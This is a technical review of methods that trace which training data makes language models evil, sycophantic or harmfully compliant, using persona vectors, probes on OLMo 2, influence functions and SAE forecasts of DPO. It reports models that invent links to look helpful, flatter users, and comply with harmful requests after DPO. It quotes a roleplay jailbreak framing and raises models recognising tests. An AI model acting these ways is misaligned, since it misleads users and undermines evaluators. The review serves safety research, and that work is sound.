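W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

A component reads its input along v_c and writes to its output along u_c. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets three requirements for a network's full components: they should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be simple. Early versions worked mainly on toy models, as did the related method in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025).

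To see how this helps with reading an update, let xₜ be the matrix's input at token t and δₜ the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The gradient with respect to the matrix is G = Σₜ δₜxₜᵀ, and the loss responds to strengthening component c at the rate

u_cᵀGv_c = Σₜ (v_c · xₜ)(u_c · δₜ)

This score has almost the same form as Goodfire's. The first factor measures how strongly the input activates the component, and the second measures how the loss responds to what the component writes. But this score describes a change to the weights themselves, which the model then uses on every input. We would still need to know what the component does on those other inputs. The optimiser and the rest of the batch also affect the step.

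Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire propose projecting gradients onto components in this way, so that each update could be described as strengthening, weakening or modifying existing components, or creating new ones. They list this as future work. So far they have decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method trains the components so that, on each input, the model's output stays the same when an adversary removes any combination of the components that seem unnecessary for that input. They also changed the model's emoticon predictions by editing a single component, which suggests that at least some components are labelled accurately.

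The decomposition is still imperfect. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant components to remove. The output had moved by a KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) of 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. An update that seems to affect only unimportant components might therefore matter.

Scaling up is another problem. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) link each component to an activation feature that it reads or writes, and train the components of each matrix to reproduce that matrix's output. They compared this with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues on one matrix from each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. To test whether components were interpretable, they showed a language model four texts that activated one component and a fifth that activated a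 different one, and asked it to find the odd one out. For Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with their components and 20% with the older method's, no better than chance. They suggest using their method to identify which mechanisms fine-tuning has changed, but have not tested this either.

*Imprint Reader* (2026) describes a weight update in words without a feature dictionary, using a model initialised from Qwen3-14B. The model's free-form descriptions are still unreliable. The method can also measure how strongly the model associates an update with a behaviour the user names, but the user must again know what to look for.

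## Ranking examples by a concept direction

A developer who already suspects one behaviour, such as flattery, can represent it as a single direction in the model's activations and rank the training examples by how far each is expected to push the model along that direction. This avoids scoring every feature in a dictionary. The developer can then remove or correct the top-ranked examples, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour has become rarer.

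### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method of this kind. Their paper, *Persona vectors* (2025), describes an automated pipeline that needs only a trait's name and a short description. The pipeline writes prompts that draw out opposite behaviours, such as evil and harmless answers, and records the model's activations on both. The difference between the two sets of activations is the trait's direction v, or persona vector. The main experiments covered three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination, which means making up facts) and two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To check the vectors, the researchers used them to steer the models. The evil vector made a model talk about unethical acts, and the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user.

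To score a training example with prompt x and response y, the model first writes its own response y′ to the same prompt. Let a(x, y) be the activation at a chosen layer when the model reads x followed by y. The projection difference is

PD(x, y) = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

A positive score means that the training response shows more of the trait than the model's own response does, so training on it should strengthen the trait.

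To see why the baseline matters, suppose v stands for pirate speech. In one training example, the user asks for a sea story in a pirate's voice. The training response might lie at 8 along v and the model's own story at 7.5. In another, the user asks for 6 + 7 and the training response gives the answer in pirate speech. That response might lie at 5 and the model's own answer at 0. The story ranks first without the baseline, by 8 to 5, but the arithmetic example ranks first once the baseline is subtracted, by 5 to 0.5. The second ranking is more sensible because the model can already write pirate stories on request and has little left to learn from another.

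The baseline also fits the way the loss works. Suppose we trained the model on responses sampled from its own distribution p(y | x). The average gradient of the loss would be

Σ_y p(y | x) ∇[−log p(y | x)] = −∇ Σ_y p(y | x) = −∇1 = 0

so on average these responses would not push the model in any direction. The projection difference also averages zero on such responses. The plain projection v · a(x, y) does not, and it would flag a model's ordinary output as a cause of whatever traits the model already has.

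Anthropic tested the score on datasets that induce the three traits, some indirectly. For example, training on maths problems with mistaken solutions made the model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate. A dataset's projection difference, computed before training, predicted well which traits the dataset would induce.

Anthropic then scored samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with language models. The researchers fine-tuned models on the samples with the highest scores for a trait, on those with the lowest and on random ones. The high-scoring samples produced more of the trait than the random ones, and the low-scoring samples typically produced less. This held even after a language model filtered out the samples that openly showed the trait, so the score reflects something that a reader would miss. For example, requests for romantic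 roleplay scored highly for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions promoted hallucination.

The method scores each sample separately, and Anthropic says it can flag individual samples. But the training runs used groups of samples, so they show only that high-scoring samples, as a group, teach more of the trait.

### Tracing a behaviour in OLMo 2

A persona vector starts from a trait that someone can describe, whereas *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) starts from a change that training has already caused. The paper studies the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, a family of open models from the research institute AllenAI. AllenAI publishes its training data and intermediate checkpoints, so other researchers can repeat one stage of the training with altered data. The model went through SFT and then DPO on 378,341 preference pairs. To make the pairs, AllenAI sampled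 responses to each prompt from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. The best response became the chosen one, and another picked at random became the rejected one.

As a side effect, DPO made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting constraint. When Xiao and Aranguri asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, both the SFT checkpoint, from before DPO, and the DPO checkpoint refused. When they added "(no more than 50 words)", the SFT checkpoint still refused, but the DPO checkpoint complied in 95% of responses. The effect was weaker for most requests. Over 120 harmful requests with a formatting constraint, taken from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the DPO model gave harmful answers about 7.6% of the time and the SFT model almost never did. In the 32-billion-parameter version the rate was 25%. Safety tests usually leave out such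 constraints, so they would miss the problem.

The method represents both the change in behaviour and each preference pair as a difference between activations. For a prompt p, let r₀ be the SFT checkpoint's response and r₁ the DPO checkpoint's response. For a training pair with prompt x, let y⁺ be the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. Then

behaviour difference vector: b = a(p, r₁) − a(p, r₀)

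datapoint difference vector: d = a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)

score = (b · d) / (‖b‖ ‖d‖)

Here a is the average activation over the tokens of the response. All activations come from the SFT checkpoint, even for responses generated by the DPO checkpoint. The rejected response is the baseline in d, just as the model's own response is the baseline in the projection difference.

The score is a cosine, so it doesn't depend on the length of d. If b = (1, 0), a pair with d = (1, 0) scores 1 and a pair with d = (4, 3) scores 0.8, even though the second d extends four times as far along b. Ranking by projection difference would put the second pair first.

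A single prompt gives a noisy vector, so Xiao and Aranguri averaged over many. They had a language model write 8,000 harmful requests and sampled 100 responses to each, with and without a constraint, from both checkpoints. On 150 of the requests, only the DPO checkpoint produced harmful answers, and only with a constraint. They used the average of b over these 150 requests as the probe. When they steered the SFT model with it, harmful answers to constrained requests rose from 0% to 29%, while answers to the same requests without a constraint hardly changed. The probe therefore seems specific to this behaviour rather than to harm in general.

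In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful or crude request and the rejected response refused. One request was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The lowest-ranked pairs had the opposite pattern, and some of their refusals look excessive, such as a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme.

### Removing pairs and swapping labels

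To test the ranking, Xiao and Aranguri changed the top-ranked pairs and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. In some runs they removed the pairs. In others they swapped the labels, so that training would favour the refusal. They compared the probe with random choice, with LESS (the method that compares gradients) and with GPT-5-mini, which rated how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. With unchanged data, the harmful response rate was 7.63%. The other rates, in per cent, were:

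| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the data, cut the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels cut it by 78%. These are the best results in the table for that number of pairs. But with only 3,000 pairs removed, the probe did worse than both LESS and GPT-5-mini, and with 12,000 it was about level with LESS.

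Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure local sensitivity, which becomes noisy further down the ranking, while similarity between activations stays meaningful. That may be right, but the results are also noisy. Removing random pairs gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%. The confidence intervals, mostly between ±0.2 and ±0.5 points, come from resampling the test prompts, so they leave out variation between training runs. The probe's results for swapping also fall from 6.33% at 12,000 pairs to 1.66% at 30,000, which is hard to explain by the quality of the ranking alone.

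Swapping the labels of 30,000 randomly chosen pairs also reduced the rate, by 35% to 4.96%, so the probe's ranking does not account for the whole 78% reduction. Random swaps may work because wrong labels weaken everything the model learns from DPO, including this behaviour. The scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fit that explanation. DPO had raised them from 53.8% to 72.5%, and they fell back to about 68% after 30,000 swaps, whether the pairs were chosen by the probe or at random. Removing pairs did not lower the scores on mathematics or on following instructions.

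The data came from 20 language models, so Xiao and Aranguri also calculated the share of each model's chosen responses that appeared in the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They then dropped every pair with a response from any of the four models with the highest shares. With the plain probe, this cut the harmful response rate to 2.33%. A variant that compares each pair with the 150 vectors separately and keeps the highest cosine led to a slightly different four models being dropped, and cut the rate to 1.17%. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a shorter account of the same study, gives this as an 84% reduction.

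This intervention is much less targeted than removing 30,000 pairs. The four models that the variant selected had written the chosen response in about 92,600 pairs, a quarter of the dataset, and Xiao and Aranguri also dropped the pairs in which one of these models had written the rejected response. The evidence for excluding each model was modest. Under the plain probe, InternLM-2.5-20B had the largest share of its chosen responses in the top 3,000, but that share was only 1.9%, compared with 0.8% for the whole dataset.

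Ranking all the pairs took about 12 hours on one H100 (a data-centre GPU) and cost $30. LESS took 128 hours and cost $320, and the ratings from GPT-5-mini cost $500. But the 12 hours don't include building the probe, which by Xiao and Aranguri's description meant generating and grading 3.2 million responses, over four times as many as GPT-5-mini rated for the ranking. LESS used the same 150 prompts as queries, so it also depends on this work, whereas the toxicity ranking needs no such prompts.

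### Knowing what to look for

The probe depends on the DPO checkpoint's responses, so a developer must first train the model, notice the problem and collect examples of it. In this form, the method can trace an effect only after it has appeared. But the formula itself needs only activations from the SFT checkpoint, so a developer who feared this behaviour could write the harmful responses by hand, or get them from another model, and rank the pairs before training. Xiao and Aranguri did not try this.

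To look for unexpected behaviours, they took random user prompts and random training pairs, computed the cosine between every b and every d, and grouped rows and columns with similar patterns. One group linked prompts that the DPO model answered with more bold text to training pairs that favoured it. A separate count confirmed that bold markers rose from 1.1 per response before DPO to 6.1 after. Another group concerned longer replies to greetings, and a third concerned compliance with harmful requests. In OLMo 3 7B, the method identified harmful roleplay prompts for which the rate of harmful responses rose from 39.3% to 70.0% during DPO.

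A person still has to examine the groups and decide which matter. Xiao and Aranguri credit this procedure with revealing the problem with formatting constraints, but Goodfire traces the original discovery to the format of certain prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M and does not claim that grouping alone would have found the behaviour again. The procedure compares responses from before and after DPO, so it too works only once the model has been trained.

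### Influence on a concept

Persona vectors and the OLMo 2 probe compare activations, and neither calculates what training would do to the weights. Concept Influence does. Kowal and colleagues take an ordinary influence function and replace the loss on a test answer with the activation of a concept on that answer, f(θ) = v · a(x_test). With the sign convention used earlier, the score of training example z is

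CI(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_z(θ)

A positive score means that extra weight on z would raise the concept's activation. The test answer's incidental wording matters less than before, because the score uses only the part of the answer's representation that lies along v. Kowal and colleagues sampled the test answers from the fine-tuned model and used those that a judge rated highest for the trait, so the full method also requires a model that has already been fine-tuned.

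The simplified score v · g, which compares the concept direction with the loss gradient at one layer, leads to two methods that need less compute. Kowal and colleagues argue that a large gradient reflects a large gap between the activations on the training response and on the model's own response. Replacing g with that gap gives the projection difference. Dropping the model's own response as well leaves v · a(x, y), which they call the vector filter. The argument is plausible but loose, since the gradient may not point along the gap. Both methods use only the model before fine-tuning, so a developer can compute the scores in advance.

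| Score | Needs the fine-tuned model | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | No | 57 |
| Projection difference | No | 142 |
| Concept Influence | Yes | 1,170 |
| Ordinary influence function | Yes | 1,161 |

The times for the last two exclude approximating the inverse Hessian. Most of the extra time for the projection difference comes from generating the model's own responses.

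Kowal and colleagues compared the four scores on datasets of misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistaken solutions to maths problems. Half the examples in each dataset were benign. They removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B on the rest and had a judge rate the model's answers for evil or sycophancy.

Concept Influence gave the best results for evil in Qwen on all four datasets. Training on a small part of the data could also do more harm than training on all of it. Kowal and colleagues report an evil score of about 1 out of 100 after training on all of the insecure code, and around 10 after training on only the most influential examples.

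The scores that take little compute did well when the training data resembled the behaviour. On the opinions and medical advice datasets, they beat ordinary influence functions at predicting evil, and the projection difference beat every other method at predicting sycophancy. Kowal and colleagues think the baseline helped with sycophancy because the model was already somewhat sycophantic before fine-tuning.

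On the maths mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples. The projection difference did better but was still less reliable than the influence methods. A wrong sum contains nothing evil, so the model's activations on it may not lie along the evil direction, even if training on it makes the model more evil. This weakness matters because a developer most needs a score when the connection between the data and the behaviour is hard to see.

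The methods also rank the examples differently. Scores from the two influence methods correlated at 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the datasets. The two scores that take little compute matched Concept Influence more closely than they matched ordinary influence functions, so using a concept as the target seems to affect the ranking a good deal.

Kowal and colleagues then tried a dataset that nobody had deliberately contaminated. OASST1 contains over 10,000 conversation trees written by volunteers, of which 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its score on a test of conversation and instruction-following from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When they trained on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest, the model still reached 67 on the test, and its evil score was 0.8. The vector filter gave the best result, although it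 was the crudest score. But the gain in safety is small in absolute terms, and some of it may come from training on less data, since the evil score rose with the amount of data.

### The same data in another training run

All these rankings depend on the model that supplies the activations or gradients. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for gradient-based scores by fine-tuning eleven OLMo, Qwen and Llama models on datasets of bad advice. On car advice, the scores from most pairs of models had rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for the same model with different random seeds. On career and educational advice, some correlations between models were negative. Scores from other models still helped to filter the data for OLMo 3 7B, but usually less than OLMo's own scores did. Paulo and colleagues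 did not test concept directions, which also come from a particular model's activations and may transfer just as poorly.

Training choices can change the outcome even when the data and the starting model stay the same. The projection difference is computed from the data and the starting model, so it would predict the same result whichever choices were made. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a comparison in which fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code with LoRA moved its activations along a misalignment direction, whereas full fine-tuning on the same data did not. Mukherjee and colleagues found that training only the last three layers on unsafe medical advice made a model less likely to give unsafe advice on other subjects than training only the first three, even at the same rate of unsafe medical answers.

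A single direction may also be too simple to describe a trait. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), the directions that a Qwen2.5 model develops after training on bad code and on bad medical advice only partly overlap. A vector built from one kind of misbehaviour could therefore score examples that teach the other kind too low.

### From groups to single examples

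When half of a dataset is benign, a ranking can do well just by separating the bad examples from the good. Ranking the bad examples among themselves is harder. Paulo and colleagues tried this with 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They had the fine-tuned model answer 44 test prompts ten times each and used the gradients of the answers as the query, weighting each answer by how far its alignment score was from the average for that prompt. They trained twelve models for each condition, with different seeds and data orders, so their results depend less on chance than Xiao and Aranguri's do.

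After training on all the advice, OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers 45% of the time. Training without the most influential 20% of examples lowered the rate to about 40%, and training without the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples rated most harmful by WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, made no significant difference.

Paulo and colleagues also sorted the examples by influence, divided them into ten equal groups and trained on each group separately. Training on the most influential group gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random group, and training on the least influential group gave a rate about 20 points lower. Between these extremes, the rate mostly followed the ranking. Each group had about 590 examples, and none of these studies checked a whole ranking by retraining on smaller groups. Part of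 the effect may reflect how thoroughly the model learned to give bad advice. After training on the least influential 20% of examples, it gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all of them.

The OLMo 2 experiment shows how far such tests are from measuring the effect of single examples. Removing 30,000 pairs lowered the harmful response rate by 4.77 points, an average of 0.00016 points per pair. The test used 12,000 responses, so one more harmful response raises the rate by 0.008 points, about 50 times the average effect of a pair. Removing the first 3,000 pairs lowered the rate by an average of 0.0008 points per pair, and removing the next 27,000 lowered it by about a tenth as much per pair. The ranking therefore seems roughly right at the scale of thousands of pairs, but many of the 30,000 could have the wrong score without changing the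 result.

*From Data to Behavior* makes forecasts only for whole datasets and leaves identifying individual examples to later work. To test one pair's score, a researcher could take one training step on that pair and measure how far the activations on other prompts move along the probe. Neither Xiao and Aranguri nor Kowal and colleagues report such a test.

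## Forecasting what a preference dataset will teach

To rank examples by a concept direction, a developer needs a named trait or an observed change, and with a new preference dataset they may have neither. The labels can still help predict what the model will learn. If the chosen responses in some part of the data use a feature more than the rejected ones do, the model will probably use it more after training, even if nobody thought to look for it.

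In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire turned this idea into two procedures that scan a whole preference dataset before DPO begins. They ran their main tests on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, using Dolci, the public data AllenAI used to post-train OLMo 3. Dolci's preference set has 259,922 pairs. They first fine-tuned the base model on Dolci's 2.15 million instruction examples. DPO starts from this SFT model, and the forecasts use only its activations.

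They read those activations with an SAE of about 65,000 features. According to the main text, they trained it on layer 24 of the model's 32 layers, but the appendix gives layer 20 and a different source of web text. The appendix also reports that the SAE captured 83% of the variance in the activations on Dolci, so the forecasts miss the other 17%.

### Why compare the two responses

For a pair with prompt x, chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, let

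Δ_θ = log [π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − log [π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]

where π₀ is the SFT model and π_θ is the model in training. This measures how much more training has raised the probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. The DPO loss is −log σ(βΔ_θ), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Before the first step the two models are identical, so Δ_θ is zero for every pair and the gradient of the loss is

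−(β/2) [∇log π_θ(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π_θ(y⁻ | x)]

Anything that contributes equally to both terms cancels out. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measured this on pairs from UltraFeedback, another preference dataset. In models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, more than 90% of the entries in a representative DPO gradient were near zero, compared with 4–20% for SFT. The paper's explanation is that the two responses often share many tokens, especially near the beginning.

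The difference between the responses also determines where training would end up if it ran to completion. If training maximises a reward r but pays a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from π₀, the best possible model is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Now suppose the reward is a sum of parts rⱼ, one for each concept that the labels favour or disfavour. Compared with the SFT model, the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one rise by

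(1/β) Σⱼ [rⱼ(x, y⁺) − rⱼ(x, y⁻)]

Suppose the labellers slightly preferred pirate speech, so that it adds 0.5 to the reward. With β = 1, full training would multiply the odds of a pirate answer over an equally good plain one by e^0.5, or about 1.65. With β = 0.1, it would multiply them by e⁵, or about 148. The data show the direction of the change, but its size also depends on training settings such as β.

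The sum assumes that concepts contribute independently, which Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge is often false. For example, if chosen responses are both longer and more flattering, the labels alone cannot show whether people preferred the length or the flattery. The formula also describes an ideal end point, whereas the researchers trained for a single pass over the pairs.

### Starting from the prompt

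The prompt-conditioned procedure looks for the features that chosen responses gain, relative to rejected ones, when the prompt expresses a certain concept.

The method first runs the SFT model and the SAE over every pair. For each feature, it records the highest activation on the prompt, on the chosen response and on the rejected response. (A variant instead records the share of tokens on which the feature is active.) It then subtracts the rejected value from the chosen value to get a difference for each feature and pair.

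Next, the procedure groups the features into clusters, because a large SAE tends to split one recognisable behaviour into many narrow features. Features that activate on the same prompts form a prompt cluster A. Features whose chosen-minus-rejected differences rise and fall together across training pairs form a response cluster R.

Each pair then gets a score for how strongly its prompt expresses A, and a score u for how far its chosen response exceeds its rejected response along R. To compute u, the procedure standardises each feature's difference against the whole dataset and averages over the features in R. It selects the pairs whose prompts express A most strongly and calculates

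effect(A, R) = (mean of u over the selected pairs) − (mean of u over all other pairs)

A large positive effect suggests that DPO will push the model towards R on prompts of type A. The procedure ranks all combinations of A and R and displays them in a viewer, with example prompts and descriptions written by GPT-5-mini.

Looking at each type of prompt separately matters most for behaviours that are good in some contexts and bad in others. For example, if refusals are more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, the dataset teaches caution when the prompts are requests for weapons, but unhelpfulness when they are requests for ordinary advice. An average over all prompts would hide this difference.

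### Starting from the response

The feature-conditioned procedure starts from a concept in the responses and searches for the parts of the dataset where the labels reward or penalise it.

It uses a fixed set of 814 response-feature clusters, which Bhalla and colleagues built by linking features that tend to be active on the same texts. For a given pair, let c_g be the share of tokens in the chosen response on which feature g is active, and r_g the same share for the rejected response. The procedure calculates two numbers for each feature cluster R:

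s = Σ_g (c_g + r_g)

u = (1/|R|) Σ_g [1(c_g > 0.01) − 1(r_g > 0.01)]

where both sums run over the features in R, |R| is the number of features in it, and 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The activity s measures how much of the concept appears anywhere in the pair. The signed disparity u runs from −1 to 1 and measures which side it appears on. The threshold keeps a feature that is active on one stray token of a long response from counting.

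The procedure groups the training pairs by their activity alone. Each pair has a list of 814 values of s, and pairs with similar lists go into the same data cluster. Bhalla and colleagues set aside the 5% of pairs with the least activity and sorted the rest into 512 clusters, with a median size of 401 pairs. The procedure then compares the mean of u inside a data cluster with its mean over the other pairs.

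The grouping has to ignore which response was chosen, because otherwise the test would detect preferences in random labels. Suppose we have eight pairs about violent fiction, each with one refusal and one story, and coin tosses pick the refusal in four pairs and the story in the other four. If we grouped the pairs by u, the four with chosen refusals would form one cluster and the rest another, and the test would show a strong preference for refusal in the first and against it in the second. If we group by s, all eight pairs fall into the same cluster, and their disparities average to zero. The prompt-conditioned procedure also avoids this problem, because it selects pairs by their prompt, which both responses share.

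### A small cluster worked through

Here is an invented data cluster of four pairs about crime fiction. The response-feature cluster is refusal, which has one feature for apologies and one for statements of inability. Each cell gives the share of tokens on which the feature is active, first in the chosen response and then in the rejected response.

| Pair | Apology | Inability | Activity s | Disparity u |
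|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.10 | 0, 0.20 | 0.30 | −1 |
| 2 | 0, 0.05 | 0.02, 0.15 | 0.22 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0, 0.08 | 0, 0.12 | 0.20 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.06, 0.04 | 0.10, 0.09 | 0.29 | 0 |

In pair 1, only the rejected response refuses, so both features count as −1. In pair 2, the inability feature passes the threshold in both responses and cancels. Both responses in pair 4 refuse, so its disparity is zero. Swapping the labels of pair 1 would change its disparity to +1 but leave its activity at 0.30 and its cluster unchanged.

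The mean disparity inside the cluster is −2.5/4 = −0.625. Suppose the mean over the rest of the dataset is +0.05, perhaps because chosen responses are longer and features have more chances to appear in them. The effect is then −0.625 − 0.05 = −0.675, so we forecast that DPO will make the model refuse less when the subject is crime fiction.

The procedure then repeats the calculation on odd-numbered and even-numbered pairs separately. If the outside mean is +0.05 in both halves, the effect is −1.05 for pairs 1 and 3 and −0.30 for pairs 2 and 4. The signs agree, so the result passes, and the procedure ranks it by the smaller size, 0.30. This cluster would be too small to appear in the viewer, which by default requires at least 25 pairs and 10 features.

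Checking that an effect has the same sign in both halves of the data is a weak test, because pure noise would pass half the time and 512 data clusters and 814 feature clusters give about 417,000 combinations before filtering. Ranking by the smaller of the two effects probably does more to keep chance results from ranking highly. Neither safeguard helps much if a dataset contains many near-copies of one prompt, since the copies will end up in both halves.

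Subtracting the outside mean also hides any disparity that is uniform across the dataset. If chosen responses used more bold text than rejected ones by the same amount in every cluster, the measured effect for bold would be zero in each cluster, yet DPO would still teach the model to use more bold. A developer would have to look at the average disparity over the whole dataset to see this.

### How well the forecasts matched the trained model

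Other groups had already used SAEs to describe datasets. Bhalla and colleagues say their contribution includes testing the descriptions against a realistic training run. They ran DPO, sampled responses to Dolci prompts from the model before and after training, passed both sets through the SAE, and compared the change in each feature cluster with the forecast. The feature-conditioned forecasts had an R² of 0.9 and the prompt-conditioned forecasts 0.58.

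Bhalla and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the rarity of the prompt clusters, which often make up about 0.1% of the data. That is around 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably. Rarity could also make the measurement noisier, in which case some of the forecasts may be more accurate than the figure indicates.

The 0.9 comes from a comparison in which each point is a cluster of SAE features, and a user would not always notice a change in a cluster. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the June 2026 post that announced the work, describes the figure more broadly, as a measure of how well the method predicts the behaviours that DPO will amplify or suppress.

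Bhalla and colleagues also took the prompts from Dolci, and they do not mention holding any back from training. DPO directly raises the probability of the chosen responses to these prompts, so we should expect the model's own responses to drift towards them. Predicting behaviour on inputs unlike the training data is harder, such as whether training on insecure code will make a model malicious in conversation. The 0.9 gives no information about that kind of generalisation.

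The forecast and the result were both measured with SAE features. If a feature is misleading, it will mislead in the same way on the training data and on the trained model's responses, so the two will still agree. Length might also contribute to the agreement. If chosen responses are longer and DPO makes the model write longer responses, features that appear mainly in long texts will rise in both the forecast and the result, whatever they are supposed to represent.

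A high R² can also hide errors of scale. The paper describes its result as a correlation, which would still be perfect if every actual change were a tenth of the predicted one. Like the projection difference, the forecast also does not account for training settings such as β and the learning rate. When Bhalla and colleagues planted new traits in the preference pairs, they found that they also had to either plant them in the SFT data or lower β and raise the learning rate, and changing those settings made the model less capable. A dataset may therefore clearly favour a trait and still fail to teach it if the SFT model almost never shows that trait.

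The figure also doesn't apply to single pairs. The forecasts average over hundreds or thousands of pairs, and in a median-sized data cluster, swapping the labels of one pair changes the mean disparity by at most 2/401, or 0.005. The viewer lets a user click through to the individual pairs in a suspicious cluster, but nobody tested the effect of any one pair by training a model with and without it.

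Bhalla and colleagues do not report how well a simpler method, such as asking a language model to read the dataset or counting words and formatting marks, would have predicted the same changes. Goodfire argues that a language model reading the dataset has to guess what training will teach, whereas its own method can measure it. But the SAE measures which concepts the SFT model represents while reading a response, and whether the model will learn them still has to be inferred. In the OLMo 2 experiment, GPT-5-mini's ratings did better than the probe when only 3,000 pairs were removed, so looking inside the model has no obvious advantage.

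### What Dolci taught

The tests of particular behaviours are in some ways better evidence than the R², because they used new prompts and did not use the SAE to score answers. The feature-conditioned procedure suggested that DPO on Dolci would weaken refusals. In many pairs, the chosen response complies with an unsafe request and the rejected response refuses. Fictional framings are common. For example, one prompt describes an imaginary city without ethics and asks the model, playing a rogue AI, to find a dealer for a certain substance, and the chosen response plays along.

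The average rate of harmful responses on a set of safety tests rose after DPO, from 15.7% to 21.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 12.0% to 13.2% in OLMo 3 7B and from 9.0% to 14.3% in OLMo 3.1 32B. It rose from 7.4% to 19.7% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Bhalla and colleagues trained on a different preference dataset, Tulu 3. When asked to describe, for a thriller, a character who had illegally converted a handgun to fire automatically, the model refused before DPO and tried to help afterwards.

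Some of the change was welcome. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 88.8% of a set of harmless requests before DPO and 98.8% afterwards, and its average score on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks rose from 40.4% to 43.4%. DPO seems to have made the model more compliant in general. A forecast that refusals would become rarer was therefore correct, but a developer would still need to know which prompts the model would stop refusing.

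The prompt-conditioned procedure turned up four narrower behaviours. Bhalla and colleagues tested each on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 prompts:

| Behaviour | Measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links on sensitive topics | Links that do not work | 37 | 412 |
| Flattery on pseudo-physics | Praise for the user, from 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 |
| Odd fan fiction | Typical plot elements, from 1 to 7 | 3.26 | 3.87 |
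| Recognition of benchmarks | Share named correctly | 8% | 25% |

The links came from prompts that asked for resources on subjects such as stereotypes in healthcare or the stigma of unemployment. Chosen responses included links, while rejected ones tended to give only the names of organisations. The trained model produced far more links, and a manual check found that almost all were made up. Goodfire thinks the model learned to look helpful. A developer who counted links as a sign of good sourcing would have mistaken this for an improvement.

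In the physics pairs, the chosen response often opens by telling the user how deep the question is, while the rejected one goes straight to the answer. The test prompts contained fake formulas and nonsensical equations. Goodfire had expected DPO to make the model more sycophantic overall, but the model's score on a suite of 15 general sycophancy tasks hardly moved. This is a good reason to examine prompts by type, since a standard evaluation would have missed the problem. The change on the test prompts is fairly small, though, and the average answer after DPO was still near the bottom of the scale.

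The fan fiction follows a specific plot in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the fish die from the smell. The chosen responses tell the story in detail, and the rejected ones are polite refusals. The cluster makes up only 0.3% of the preference pairs, and it is hard to imagine anyone writing an evaluation for it in advance. But the SFT model already scored 3.26 on the same scale, and when Bhalla and colleagues adapted their procedure to data without pairs, they found a much larger cluster of such stories in OLMo's SFT data. DPO may have strengthened a tendency the model already had.

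The last behaviour comes from prompts that describe a research idea and several datasets, and ask which dataset suits it. The chosen response typically names one and explains why, while the rejected response may give only the same name. To test for this behaviour, Bhalla and colleagues described well-known benchmarks without naming them and counted how often the model gave the right name. They searched each response for the correct name, so a model that had learned to write longer answers might have scored higher just by mentioning more benchmarks. Naming a benchmark from its description is also different from noticing that one is being evaluated, though the ability might matter if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

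All four behaviours increased, as forecast. But Bhalla and colleagues chose them from among the most striking results, and do not say how many other forecasts they tested this way or how many failed. A developer using the viewer would want to know how often forecasts fail, because each one takes time to investigate.

It is also unclear how much of each change the suspicious cluster caused. For fan fiction and benchmark recognition, training without the cluster did not lower the score, so other data may teach the same behaviour. The procedure can forecast a change correctly but identify only some of the pairs responsible.

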